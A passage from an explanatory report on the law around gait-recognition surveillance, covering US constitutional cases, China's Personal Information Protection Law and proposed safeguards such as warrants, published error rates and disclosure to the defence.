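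In September 2026 members of Congress revived a bill that would stop federal agencies from using biometric surveillance systems unless Congress had explicitly authorised them (Kimery, 2026, *US lawmakers revive broader federal biometric surveillance moratorium*). A 2020 version named gait. The revived bill is not law, so federal agents are still free to commission a gait comparison.

The US Constitution probably offers limited protection against gait recognition. In United States v Dionisio (1973), the Supreme Court held that people have no reasonable expectation of privacy in the sound of their voice, which they expose to the public every day, and compared it to a face. A court could easily apply the same reasoning to the way someone walks. In Carpenter v United States (2018), however, the court required a warrant for a week or more of mobile-phone location records because they reveal so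 much about a person's life. Police who used gait to follow someone across a city's cameras for weeks might need a warrant for the same reason, but the Supreme Court has not decided such a case.

### China's rules on public collection

Chinese law treats biometric data as sensitive, but gives the authorities wide scope to collect it in public. Under Article 26 of the Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, anyone who installs cameras or identification equipment in a public place may do so only if public security requires it, and must put up clear signs. They may use the images for other purposes only if each person separately consents. The article covers any equipment that identifies people, so it applies to gait recognition as well as face recognition.

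A shopping centre that tracked customers by their gait for marketing would break this rule unless the customers agreed. Police could still use gait to search for a suspect, because public security is the purpose the law permits. Article 26 also does not require a judge or independent authority to approve live searches, as EU law does.

China's more detailed rules cover gait unevenly. Regulations on public video systems, in force since April 2025, ban cameras in places such as hotel rooms and changing rooms. Rules on facial recognition followed in June 2025, but they apply only to faces. China also published a national standard on the security of gait recognition data in 2022, but it is voluntary, and protecting the data from theft does not limit how the police may use it.

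### Which safeguards would prevent a false accusation?

Campaigners and researchers have proposed bans, warrant requirements, limits on how police use a match, published error rates and disclosure to the defence. They made most of these proposals for face recognition, and some suit gait recognition better than others.

A ban prevents false matches only in the situations it covers. Privacy International wants to ban live facial recognition but would let police search recorded images in serious cases with a judge's approval. If Parliament took the same approach to gait, the law would protect marchers from live monitoring but would not affect most criminal investigations, because they start from recordings. A total ban would also prevent false accusations based on recorded footage, but police would lose some useful leads against masked offenders.

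Warrants are better at controlling the purpose of a search than its accuracy. A judge can refuse to let police search footage of a peaceful march, or insist on a smaller gallery. But a judge told that two walks are a 94% match needs to know how often two different people's walks score that high, and possibly nobody knows. The legal scholar Gikay (2026) proposes that police approve routine uses of facial recognition themselves but need independent approval for more sensitive ones. For gait, searching a large gallery for a masked culprit should probably count as sensitive, because it can produce many false matches and police may have little other evidence to check them against.

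Treating a match as a lead only would keep weak evidence away from a jury. It would do less for a suspect before trial. The former police officer in the pipe bomb case never faced a charge, but armed agents searched her home and her employer put her on leave. Police could reduce this risk by requiring some independent evidence, such as phone records, before they search a home or arrest anyone. They would also have to count how many people they checked, since a search through hundreds of phone records may turn up a coincidence for someone. (Rules for the police would not have stopped a news site from running the comparison in the first place.)

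Published error rates would help with every other safeguard, but a count of misidentifications, which Privacy International wants police to publish, can miss those that never come to light. Suppose gait searches wrongly make 60 people suspects in a year, and only 15 of them can prove it with an alibi. The official figure would then be 15 instead of 60. Independent tests on recordings of known people would avoid this problem, because the testers know which matches are wrong. Police could still usefully publish how many searches they run and how many lead to an arrest. Fraser Sampson, a former UK biometrics commissioner, argues that as police become able to do more with biometrics, they must do more to assure the public about what they are not doing (Sampson (2026), in *Why biometrics are an urgent agenda item for police oversight boards*).

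Disclosure gives the defence a chance to find mistakes the police missed. Caroline Wilson Palow and Jonah Mendelsohn of Privacy International argue that lawyers have paid too little attention to how surveillance of protests affects the right to a fair trial (Wilson Palow and Mendelsohn). Their organisation wants anyone arrested after a facial recognition search to receive the original image, the system's score, and details of the software and its training data. A New Jersey appeal court ordered similar disclosure in State v Arteaga in 2023, after police used facial recognition to find a robbery suspect.

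In a gait case, the defence would also need the scores of the other people in the gallery and the original video at its full frame rate. A score of 0.83 is much weaker evidence if nine other men in long coats scored 0.82. The defence should also learn about earlier searches with different clips or thresholds, because an operator who runs several searches and reports only the best result makes a chance resemblance look stronger than it is.
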